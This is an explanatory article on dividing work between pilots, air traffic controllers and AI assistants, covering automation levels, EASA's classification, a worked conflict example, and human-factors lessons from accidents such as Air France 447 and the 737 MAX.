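# Human-AI teaming in aviation: how pilots, controllers and AI assistants should divide the work

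## What are AI digital assistants in aviation, and what work would they share?

An AI assistant in aviation, or digital assistant, is software that advises or acts alongside a pilot, an air traffic controller or a remote operator. Developers usually build it with machine learning, so it learns its behaviour from data. Some assistants only give advice, such as a cockpit prototype that searches for airports an airliner can still reach after a storm has closed both its destination and its planned alternate. The crew then picks one. Other assistants can also act. A prototype for control towers proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway, and puts a changed order into effect if the controller does nothing for a short time. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes both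 prototypes. The researchers use the term "human-AI teaming" when a person and an AI system share tasks and adjust to each other in pursuit of a goal.

As early as the 1990s, researchers had built a Cognitive Assistant System that inferred a pilot's intentions and issued an alert when the pilot's actions did not fit the situation (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, 2025). Causse and colleagues link the current interest in such assistants to the spread of AI and a trend towards smaller cockpit crews. European control rooms also have a staffing problem, which Finck attributes partly to job cuts and to bans on recruitment and training in 2020 and 2021 (*A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, 2024).

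### How people divide the work now

*Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines different jobs for an airliner's two pilots. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path and intervenes if necessary. For example, if the aircraft is too high on approach, the pilot monitoring says so and expects a correction. If two successive challenges bring no response, the airline's procedures can direct the pilot monitoring to take control and abandon the landing, because the pilot flying may be incapacitated without any obvious sign of it.

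This kind of monitoring depends on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, takes these three parts from Mica Endsley's 1995 model. During an approach, a pilot may read the wind display correctly (perception) and recognise that the crosswind is turning into a tailwind (comprehension), but fail to foresee that the tailwind will exceed the aircraft's limit before touchdown (projection).

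Area controllers, also called en-route controllers, handle flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Their main duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. In much radar-controlled airspace, that minimum is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Each sector of airspace normally has two controllers. The executive controller talks to the pilots by radio and issues instructions. The planner controller looks further ahead and phones neighbouring sectors to arrange how aircraft will enter and leave.

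*Executive and Planner Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, illustrates how closely the two jobs are linked. An aircraft at 32,000 feet wants to climb to 40,000. The planner finds another aircraft already at 40,000 feet and bound for the same exit point, so plans for the first aircraft to leave the sector at 38,000. A third aircraft will cross at 36,000, so the planner advises the executive to allow a climb only to 34,000 at first. A few minutes later the executive notices that the first aircraft is climbing fast, and the two controllers agree that it can safely continue to 38,000. The executive then sees that two of the flight paths diverge beyond the exit point and asks the planner to negotiate a more direct route with the next sector. Once the route is agreed and the first aircraft is clear of the others, the executive lets it climb to 40,000.

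Neither controller outranks the other unless local rules provide otherwise, whereas in a cockpit the captain makes the final decision. Each controller also watches the other's work as far as time allows. SKYbrary's article notes that this mutual checking often stops errors, although it is not, and cannot formally be, part of the controllers' duties. A designer who wants to replace one of the two controllers with software will therefore miss this checking if they work from the official list of tasks. American practice is looser. The FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities*, part of its handbook for controllers, states that there are "no absolute divisions of responsibilities" within a sector team, and that the tasks are the same whether one, two or three people are present.

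Workload is the demands of a task relative to a person's capacity to meet them, and it limits how much traffic a sector can take. A controller in a conventional sector handles 10 to 15 aircraft on average, according to Finck. When traffic grows, managers split the sector, which reduces each team's load but creates more boundaries to coordinate across. SKYbrary's *The Area Controller* describes a continuous scan in which the controller gives each aircraft a second or two and tries to leave none unattended for more than a minute. The number of aircraft is only a rough measure of workload, because some flights cause much more work than others. A flight that cruises through without meeting other traffic may need only two radio exchanges, one on entering the sector and one on leaving. A conflict between two climbing aircraft takes much more work. Too little work is also a hazard, because bored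 people perform worse.

Tower controllers manage the runways, the taxiways and the airspace close to the airport. They rely mostly on visual observation (SKYbrary, *The Tower Controller*), while area controllers work from a situation display. Much of their skill lies in fitting take-offs between landings on a runway that only one aircraft should occupy at a time. Larger towers split the job among several controllers. In the United States, according to AVweb's *Who's Who In The Tower*, the "local" controller clears aircraft to use the runway, and colleagues handle ground movements, flight data and departure clearances.

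In a remote tower, the same controllers work from a room that may be far from the airport. A high-definition video panorama replaces the window, and a camera that can pan, tilt and zoom replaces the binoculars, according to *Remote airport tower concept proven and ready for deployment*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results. The first such service in routine use began in April 2015, when controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, took over the airport at Örnsköldsvik, some 80 nautical miles away; SKYbrary's *Remote Tower Service* lists later centres in Norway, Stockholm and elsewhere. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023) covers both a "single mode", with one airport per controller, and a "multiple mode", with several at once. None of this requires AI, but a remote tower already turns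 the view of the airfield into data, which software can search for, say, an aircraft entering an occupied runway.

Remote pilots fly drones from a control station on the ground, through a radio or satellite link. Cargo drones and air taxis are still in trials in Europe. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Honeywell Aerospace Leads European eVTOL Cargo Drone Integration Project* (2026) reports on a 12-partner project that plans simulations and demonstrations of remotely controlled cargo drones and of electric air taxis with a pilot on board. Other plans would remove the pilot from the air taxi too, and someone would then have to oversee all the drones and taxis over a city. Linköping University's *HAIKU* page outlines this "urban air mobility coordinator" as a person who monitors traffic and deals with non-standard situations, with an assistant to help manage the repetitive tasks. Because the job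 does not exist yet, researchers have to design the human role and the assistant together, without an established way of working to compare them with.

### Automation already in service

Pilots and controllers have worked with automation for decades. An autopilot holds or changes an aircraft's heading, altitude and speed as the crew directs. A flight management system calculates the route and guides the autopilot along it. Causse and colleagues describe both as carrying out predefined functions by fixed logic, taking little account of context. Fixed logic can still surprise people, because an autopilot has many modes and some change without a command from the pilot. A display called the flight mode annunciator shows which modes are active. The FAA identifies confusion about modes as a known weak point, based on accidents, incident reports and flight data.

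Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, and if one comes dangerously close it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last line of defence.

Finck describes the warning tools that area controllers have for different time horizons. Medium-term conflict detection supports planning by using flight plans and issued clearances to predict conflicts up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead. A tactical tool looks five to eight minutes ahead and shows whether a particular clearance would resolve a conflict. The short-term conflict alert uses surveillance data to warn of a breach of separation one or two minutes away. The controller still has to find the solution and pass it to the pilots.

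### What machine learning changes

In all these systems, programmers wrote down what the machine should do. With machine learning, developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and nobody can simply read them from a neural network. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* concludes that no amount of classroom training will let pilots follow the reasoning of such a system unless it comes with an added layer of explanation. Pilots don't need to read an autopilot's code, because an instructor can teach its modes as a finite set of rules, but there is no comparable list to teach for a trained network.

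A more advanced assistant could also take the initiative by starting a task, proposing a change of priorities or negotiating over a plan, whereas a pilot has to engage the autopilot and choose its mode. This is roughly how EASA distinguishes AI that collaborates from AI that only cooperates. According to the EUROCONTROL paper, no AI-based system in civil aviation worked with pilots or controllers in this way in early 2025.

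An assistant can take initiative without machine learning. CODA, an experimental assistant for area controllers, can take over some or all tasks when it detects that the controller is close to overload. Causse and colleagues report that a decision tree governs the switch, and the controller can see its rules on the screen. A trained network that only displays a forecast, by contrast, is opaque and takes no initiative. Many prototypes combine rules with trained models. FOCUS, a cockpit assistant for pilots recovering from a sudden shock, uses a trained model to recognise the shock from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, then uses standard emergency procedures to determine which instrument the pilot should be looking at. Causse and colleagues still list automatic detection of the shock as a future addition. Since calling a system an "assistant" reveals little about how it produces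 its output, it is useful to ask which parts of each system are learned.

Most of these prototypes are narrow, meaning that their developers trained them for one job with a limited range of possible outputs, such as a runway sequence or a short list of airports. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are trained on vast quantities of text and can respond to almost any request in fluent language. That would make conversation with a pilot easier, but it also makes the range of possible answers far harder to test in advance. Language models also sometimes produce plausible fabrications, known as hallucinations. For these reasons, the EUROCONTROL paper predicts that aviation assistants will rely on narrow machine learning. However, AdaptiveCoPilot, a system that Causse and colleagues include in their review, uses a language model to adapt visual, spoken and written guidance to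 a pilot's mental workload, as estimated from brain activity. Its developers tried it with eight licensed pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit.

### The HAIKU project

Several of the prototypes came out of HAIKU, a European research project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025. TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, an entry in the European Commission's database of transport research, puts its cost at about €8.2 million, of which the EU paid €5.8 million. The project had six use cases, which CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists in its progress report:

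| Use case | Who gets the help | What the assistant is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airline pilot | Recovering from startle, a reflex to a sudden, intense event that briefly impairs thought and action |
| 2 | Airline crew | Planning a route and changing it in flight |
| 3 | Urban air mobility coordinator | Managing drone and air taxi traffic |
| 4 | Tower or remote tower controller | Routine, repetitive tasks for aircraft on approach |
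| 5 | Airport safety staff | Finding safety problems in airport data |
| 6 | Airport staff and passengers | Monitoring conditions that spread infectious disease indoors |

The last two are somewhat removed from live flight operations. None of the six covers area control, so evidence on that has to come from other projects, such as CODA.

HAIKU's researchers tested cockpit and tower prototypes in human-in-the-loop simulations, in which real pilots or controllers use the system in a simulator. This method lets researchers stage a lightning strike or a closed airport without endangering anyone, and observe what people do as well as ask them what they think. Its usual weakness is that few people take part. Of the cockpit trials for which Causse and colleagues report participant numbers, from HAIKU and elsewhere, the largest had eight pilots.

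CORDIS's *AI Digital Assistants for aviation safety* lists the project's research questions, the first of which was what relationship between human and AI to recommend for each application. The designers of the tower prototype gave it the task of ordering the traffic and let it revise the order unprompted. The controller can veto the order, but only for a short time. If the order is wrong or the software stops, the controller has to notice and rebuild the sequence while aircraft are already on approach. The same decisions arise for every assistant, in the cockpit or on the ground: which tasks it takes, who may start them, who has the final say, and what the person must still be able to do when it fails.

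## How can tasks and authority be divided between a person and an AI assistant?

The best-known early scheme for dividing work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a 1951 American report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed people as better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. It listed machines as better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once. Under this approach, the designer gives each task to whichever does it better.

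Some of the entries are out of date. Computers now store far more than any controller can remember, and trained networks can pick out aircraft in camera images. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized the method itself in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), where "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that a machine never simply takes a person's place in a task, because introducing it changes the remaining work. For instance, if software takes over the search for conflicts between aircraft, the controller has the new task of judging whether it has found them all. The original task list does not include this, so a designer working from that list will not assign it to anyone.

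### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's list gives a task either to the person or to the machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put a series of steps between the two in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In outline, it runs:

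1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer cuts the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports only when the person asks.
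9. The computer acts, and reports only when it determines that it should.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and takes no account of the person.

Level 5 is management by consent, in which the AI acts only after the person approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the AI acts unless the person stops it. The tower assistant that changes the runway order unless the controller objects works at level 6. If a controller is too busy to answer, a level 5 assistant drops even a good proposal, while a level 6 assistant carries out even a bad one.

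Other fields use different names for the same pair. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, calls a human "in the loop" if the system needs their explicit approval and "on the loop" if they supervise and can intervene in exceptional cases.

The ten levels mostly describe decisions and actions, with little about information. Software that selects which aircraft to highlight on the display could leave the controller at level 1, since it offers no options and takes no action, but it would still influence the controller's later decisions.

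### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four functions, based on the stages of human information processing. Information acquisition means sensing and registering data. Information analysis means holding the data in memory and drawing inferences from it. Decision-making means choosing among alternatives, and action implementation means carrying out the choice. Each function can have its own level of automation, from low to high.

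Two systems already used in airliners show why a single number is not enough to describe how work is divided between a person and a machine. The collision avoidance system gathers the data, assesses the threat and selects a climb or descent, but in most aircraft the pilot flies the manoeuvre. With the autopilot, by contrast, the crew chooses the heading or altitude and the system does the flying.

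In the 2000 paper's method, the designer picks a candidate level of automation for each function and assesses how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The same level could therefore suit one task and be too risky for another, and the paper did not prescribe one best combination.

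### EASA's six classes

EASA started its own classification from the four functions. The version below comes from Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, non-binding guidance published in March 2024. EASA uses "authority" to mean that one member of the team can decide something without needing the other's approval.

| Level | User's authority | What the system contributes, in EASA's words |
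|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Full | "Automation support" to information acquisition and information analysis |
| 1B, human assistance | Full | "Automation support to decision-making" |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Full | "Directed decision and automatic action implementation" |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Partial | "Supervised automatic decision and action implementation" |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Limited, upon alerting | "Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation" |
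| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Not applicable | "Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation" |

In the last four rows, "directed" means that the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. "Supervised" means that the user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions with relative independence. "Safeguarded" means that, after an alert, the user can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. "Non-supervised" means that no user is involved.

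In EASA's examples, software that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is at level 1B. An assistant that configures the aircraft for approach after the pilot has decided to land is at 2A. A virtual co-pilot that shares goals with the pilot and renegotiates tasks in conversation is at 2B. At 3A, one operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight when an alert requires it.

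The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear than the table suggests. According to one passage of Issue 2, only the user carries out the chosen action at Level 1. But according to a nearby note, a Level 1 system may carry out some actions automatically, and this doesn't affect its level. An assistant that transmits an instruction the controller has selected fits EASA's description of 2A, but a developer could cite the note to argue for 1B. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level if in doubt.

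A system's level is permanent and set by the most it can do, so an assistant that gives advice all day but can take over one task at 2B is a 2B system. Issue 2 also classifies only systems that contain machine learning, so a hand-written program would have no EASA level even if it took over half a controller's work. A trained network that only tidied the display would be 1A. EASA designed the classes to help determine how much assurance a learned system needs, so they are a poor guide to how much automation a control room contains.

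In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its guidance for comment until 12 August. It would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators that September also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making.

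*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft's opening chapters, gives more detail but carries much less authority than EASA's text. According to the post, the sub-levels from 1A to 3B remain, and Level 3 gains two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system emulates a human overseer. The quality of delegated oversight would therefore depend on another piece of software.

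### From cooperation to collaboration

At 2A, the AI helps the user reach their own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. The AI reports what it is doing, but EASA does not expect the two to share situation awareness and does not treat communication as a paramount capability. At 2B, the person and the AI pursue a shared goal, share situation awareness and can reassign tasks as they go, so communication becomes essential. EASA uses the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, and notes that an AI system has only a "situation representation".

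EASA illustrates collaboration with a descent in which the goal is to manage the flight profile. The AI is responsible for speed, using the throttles and airbrakes, and the pilot is responsible for attitude and trim. While this division holds, the pilot does not use the throttles.

The "allocation scheme" is the full set of tasks that either side could receive, and it is fixed at levels 2A and 2B. The "allocation pattern" is who has which tasks at a given time. The designer sets the pattern in advance at 2A, but it can change during the flight at 2B. A 2B assistant might hand speed control back to the pilot halfway through a descent, but it could not take over the radio unless its designers had included the radio in the scheme.

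*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the critical threshold between levels 2A and 2B, because one can still argue that AI up to level 2A is just more automation.

The same paper links management by exception to level 3A. Yet EASA's definition of 2B lets the AI take some decisions without approval, and one of its 2A examples is an automatic landing that continues unless the pilot decides to go around. The level therefore doesn't determine whether the AI needs consent or can act unless a person intervenes, so a specification that gives only "2A" doesn't establish whether the assistant must wait for an answer.

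### Changing the division with workload

Under adaptive allocation, the division of tasks shifts as the person's workload changes. For example, CODA, the area-control prototype, takes over tasks when it detects that the controller is close to overload. Designers of other assistants have considered leaving that decision to the operator. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in JARVIS, a European project building assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. Some participants wanted the operator to delegate a task with a simple command. Another possibility was for the AI to use workload data to offer help, which the operator could accept or decline. The participants agreed that delegating had to be almost effortless.

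The choice between these versions is again between consent and exception, this time in how the work is divided. An assistant that offers help protects the controller's authority, but the controller has to answer it at the busiest moment. Automatic takeover removes that interruption, but it relies on a workload estimate that may be wrong, and the controller may not notice that the assistant has taken a task.

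EASA's rule that a task can belong to the user or the AI, but never to both, makes a badly signalled handover more serious, because each side could act as if the other had the task. The rule also leaves no room for the kind of informal checking that two human controllers do of each other's work. If designers want either the controller or the software to check the other, they have to make that checking a separate task.

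### Two aircraft on converging tracks

To see what the levels mean in practice, suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet, each at 480 knots, on tracks that cross at right angles, and will reach the crossing point together. They are now about 62 nautical miles apart. In five minutes they will be five nautical miles apart and about to lose separation, and if nobody acts they will collide less than half a minute later.

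Sending one aircraft down to 34,000 feet would solve the problem, provided that altitude is free. Suppose the message, the crew's reply and their first response take 30 seconds, whoever sends the message. The descent takes another 60 seconds at 1,000 feet per minute. The instruction must then go out at least 90 seconds before the breach, which leaves 210 of the original 300 seconds for everything else. These timings are illustrative assumptions. EASA's definitions of the levels do not specify how much time a person should get to object.

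| Level | Who notices? | Who proposes? | Who decides? | Who acts? | How long does the controller have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Software highlights the pair | Controller | Controller | Controller | No veto deadline; 210 seconds to find a solution and send it |
| 1B | Software | Software lists possible descents and turns | Controller | Controller | No veto deadline; 210 seconds to choose and send |
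| 2A, by consent | Software | Software recommends one descent | Controller approves | Software transmits it | No veto deadline; 210 seconds to approve |
| 2B, by exception | Software or controller | Either, after exchanging information | Software, for conflicts it currently handles | Software | 30 seconds to object before it transmits |
| 3A | Software | Software | Software | Software, at once | No time to object beforehand; 160 seconds to step in after an alert |
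| 3B | Software | Software | Software | Software | None, because no controller is involved |

At the first three levels, nothing happens without the controller, so there is nothing to veto and the danger is delay. At 2B, suppose the controller is busy steering other flights around a storm and has left crossing conflicts to the software. The software announces the descent, but the controller knows that crews have just reported severe turbulence at 34,000 feet and says so. The software then proposes turning one aircraft instead. A 2A assistant would not need to be able to have this exchange.

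The 3A figure assumes that the software detects the conflict and transmits an instruction within 10 seconds, waits 40 seconds for the descent to begin, and alerts the controller when it does not. The breach is then 250 seconds away. A new instruction needs 90 of those seconds, which leaves a controller who was not following these aircraft 160 seconds to understand the problem and solve it.

A veto is useful only if the controller still has time to do something else. Suppose the software detects a conflict 300 seconds before a breach of separation, a new instruction must be given at least 90 seconds before the breach, and a controller who rejects the software's plan needs 60 seconds to devise another. If the software presents its plan within 10 seconds, the veto period could last up to 140 seconds (300 minus 10, 60 and 90). If it presents the plan only 120 seconds before the breach, a controller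 who objects at the end of a 30-second veto period has no time to devise an alternative. A fixed veto period can therefore leave enough time in one conflict but not in another, so a designer should set the period by working backwards from the last moment at which a different instruction would still succeed.

### What the levels leave out

In every row of that table, the software can be the first to notice the conflict, but the levels don't specify who would catch a conflict the software missed. Some researchers see this as a fault in the whole approach, because levels describe how much each side does but not how much each side's work depends on the other's. A 2012 US Defense Science Board report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy.

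*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, offers an alternative. The designer first identifies the points at which the person and the machine depend on each other, then asks whether each side can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct or redirect it at each point. In the example, the controller might need to see why the software selected one aircraft to move and not the other, know how early it normally flags a conflict, and be able to tell it to move the other aircraft. An assistant that allowed all of this and one that showed only an "accept" button could both be classified as 2A.

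This criticism is persuasive as advice to designers but weaker as a case for abolishing levels. A regulator assessing many applications needs a coarse scale to decide how much evidence to demand, and EASA uses its levels for that purpose. EASA's definition of level 2B also covers some of the interdependence, through shared awareness and communication. The definitions leave a larger gap at levels 1B and 2A, where a controller's approval means little if the controller cannot see the basis for the proposal.

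### Tool or teammate?

A second dispute concerns the word "teammate". The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine adopted the idea of a team in *Human-AI Teaming: State-of-the-Art and Research Needs* (2022), a report with a military perspective. Mica Endsley, whose model of situation awareness is widely used in aviation, chaired the committee that wrote the report. It treats teaming as a step beyond ordinary human-machine interaction and calls for research into how such teams work and what makes them effective.

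The FAA, by contrast, includes avoiding personification among the guiding principles of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It treats AI systems as tools that people build and use, which keeps responsibility with people. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that labelling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding acceptable, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

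Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues compared the National Academies' agenda with the concerns of people building assistants. They sorted comments from the JARVIS workshop's twenty participants, who included managers, engineers and human factors specialists, into thirteen topics and looked for each in the National Academies report. Nine matched one of the report's topics or research objectives. The other four, including error management and human capabilities, appeared only in the detailed descriptions of those objectives.

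Unlike the National Academies, participants did not raise team processes or team effectiveness. They described their current products as "a clever tool delivering information", and one asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" They also wanted to know what should happen when the system is wrong or stops working. On that subject, according to Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues, the National Academies focused on detecting bias and making the AI aware of its limits, and paid less attention to what to do after a failure.

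The workshop session lasted 25 minutes and drew on one project's managers and developers, so it cannot show whether pilots or controllers would benefit from an assistant that is closer to a teammate. It does show that this project used the word "teammate" for software that did not yet work as one.

Research on "human-AI teams" has a similar definition problem. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and found five kinds of team. One paper in the field studied a person and an AI using facial recognition to control entry to a building, and another two people and an AI taking aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one kind of team carry over to another.

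One feature they compare is how the members' work fits together. In "sequential" work, one member must finish before the next can start, while in "reciprocal" work the members go back and forth. In the converging-aircraft example, the 2A assistant works sequentially, since it proposes, the controller approves and the assistant transmits, while the 2B assistant works reciprocally. A trial of the 2A version would therefore reveal little about whether the conversation about turbulence would go well, even if both arrangements were called teams.

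EASA now uses the word "teaming" more sparingly. In Issue 2, it called all of Level 2 "human-AI teaming". Its 2026 paper for regulators uses "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft of Issue 3 applies "teaming" only to Level 2B.

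## Why do people struggle to supervise automation that is usually right?

Most of EASA's levels leave a person to watch the software and step in when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, and both are harder for someone who no longer does the work.

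### What the operator loses

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

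Knowledge fades too, because recall depends on how often people use what they know. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. People controlling a process keep in mind their predictions and decisions about it, and these take time to build up. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once has very little information to act on. Researchers call this loss of situation awareness being "out of the loop".

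Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on the wings, until the autopilot can no longer compensate. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

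### A sudden handback

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the co-pilot who was flying raised the nose. SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex* attributes this reaction to startle. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. The recordings ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

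The crew had been active in the minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots had discussed the temperature and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said "we've lost the speeds". The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds at first, but by the time it recovered, the aircraft was already climbing and losing speed.

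The stall warning then became misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA as including both the inconsistent airspeeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season.

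An autopilot that disconnects when its data become unreliable hands control to the crew just when their information is least reliable too. AI assistants pose the same problem if they stop working in situations unlike their training data, because those situations may also be unfamiliar to the crew.

### Which skills fade

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

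Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found in *Flying the Needles* (2016) that manual skills suffer as well. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a manual instrument approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots deviated more from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. Long-haul pilots use the autopilot for long periods but also make fewer landings, so the study cannot separate the effects of automation and of flying fewer approaches. The captain of Air France 447, for example, had logged 346 hours in the previous six months but only 18 landings.

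The two studies are compatible, since a pilot's control can count as "mostly intact" and still be less precise than a colleague's. Casner's result is more worrying for an assistant that makes plans or detects conflicts, because the skills that faded most in that study are the kind that such an assistant would take over.

### Modes and hidden authority

A pilot can be alert and skilled and still misunderstand what the automation is doing. Suppose one dial sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who wants a descent angle of 3.3 degrees turns the dial to "3.3". At 140 knots, that angle means losing about 800 feet per minute, but if the system is in rate mode, the same setting commands a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Nothing has broken, and the only clue to the mistake may be a small label on a display.

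Crews can also combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in many ways. An FAA working group, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reported that several airlines tried to teach these combinations as a simple ladder of automation levels but gave up after using it in operation. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the display should show the crew the system's current state and targets, whether its data are valid, whether it is nearing a limit, and how to intervene.

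The crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes lacked much of this information. A function called MCAS moved the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

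In their final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond. They also found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond properly. The pilots were supposed to be the backup for a function they had never been told about. Giving a person the final say has little value if they don't know what the software can do or how to stop it.

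### When to believe the machine

Automation bias can cause errors of omission, when the user misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when the user follows bad advice. Researchers have found both in aviation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely because it has worked well, makes errors of omission more likely. Complacency is partly reasonable, since checking takes effort and nearly always confirms that the system was right. The report describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's data-labelling mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

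It is less clear how far this applies to professionals. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training alone did not prevent the resulting errors. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks that matched their work, and three studies with similar conditions found only weak bias. Many of the others used paid online workers who had little reason to check carefully.

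*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with West Point cadets on an identification task. The public switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. Pilots and controllers may therefore also be less prone to automation bias than most laboratory participants. But the experiment did not test errors of omission, and short experiments cannot reproduce the complacency that might develop over years of using a reliable system.

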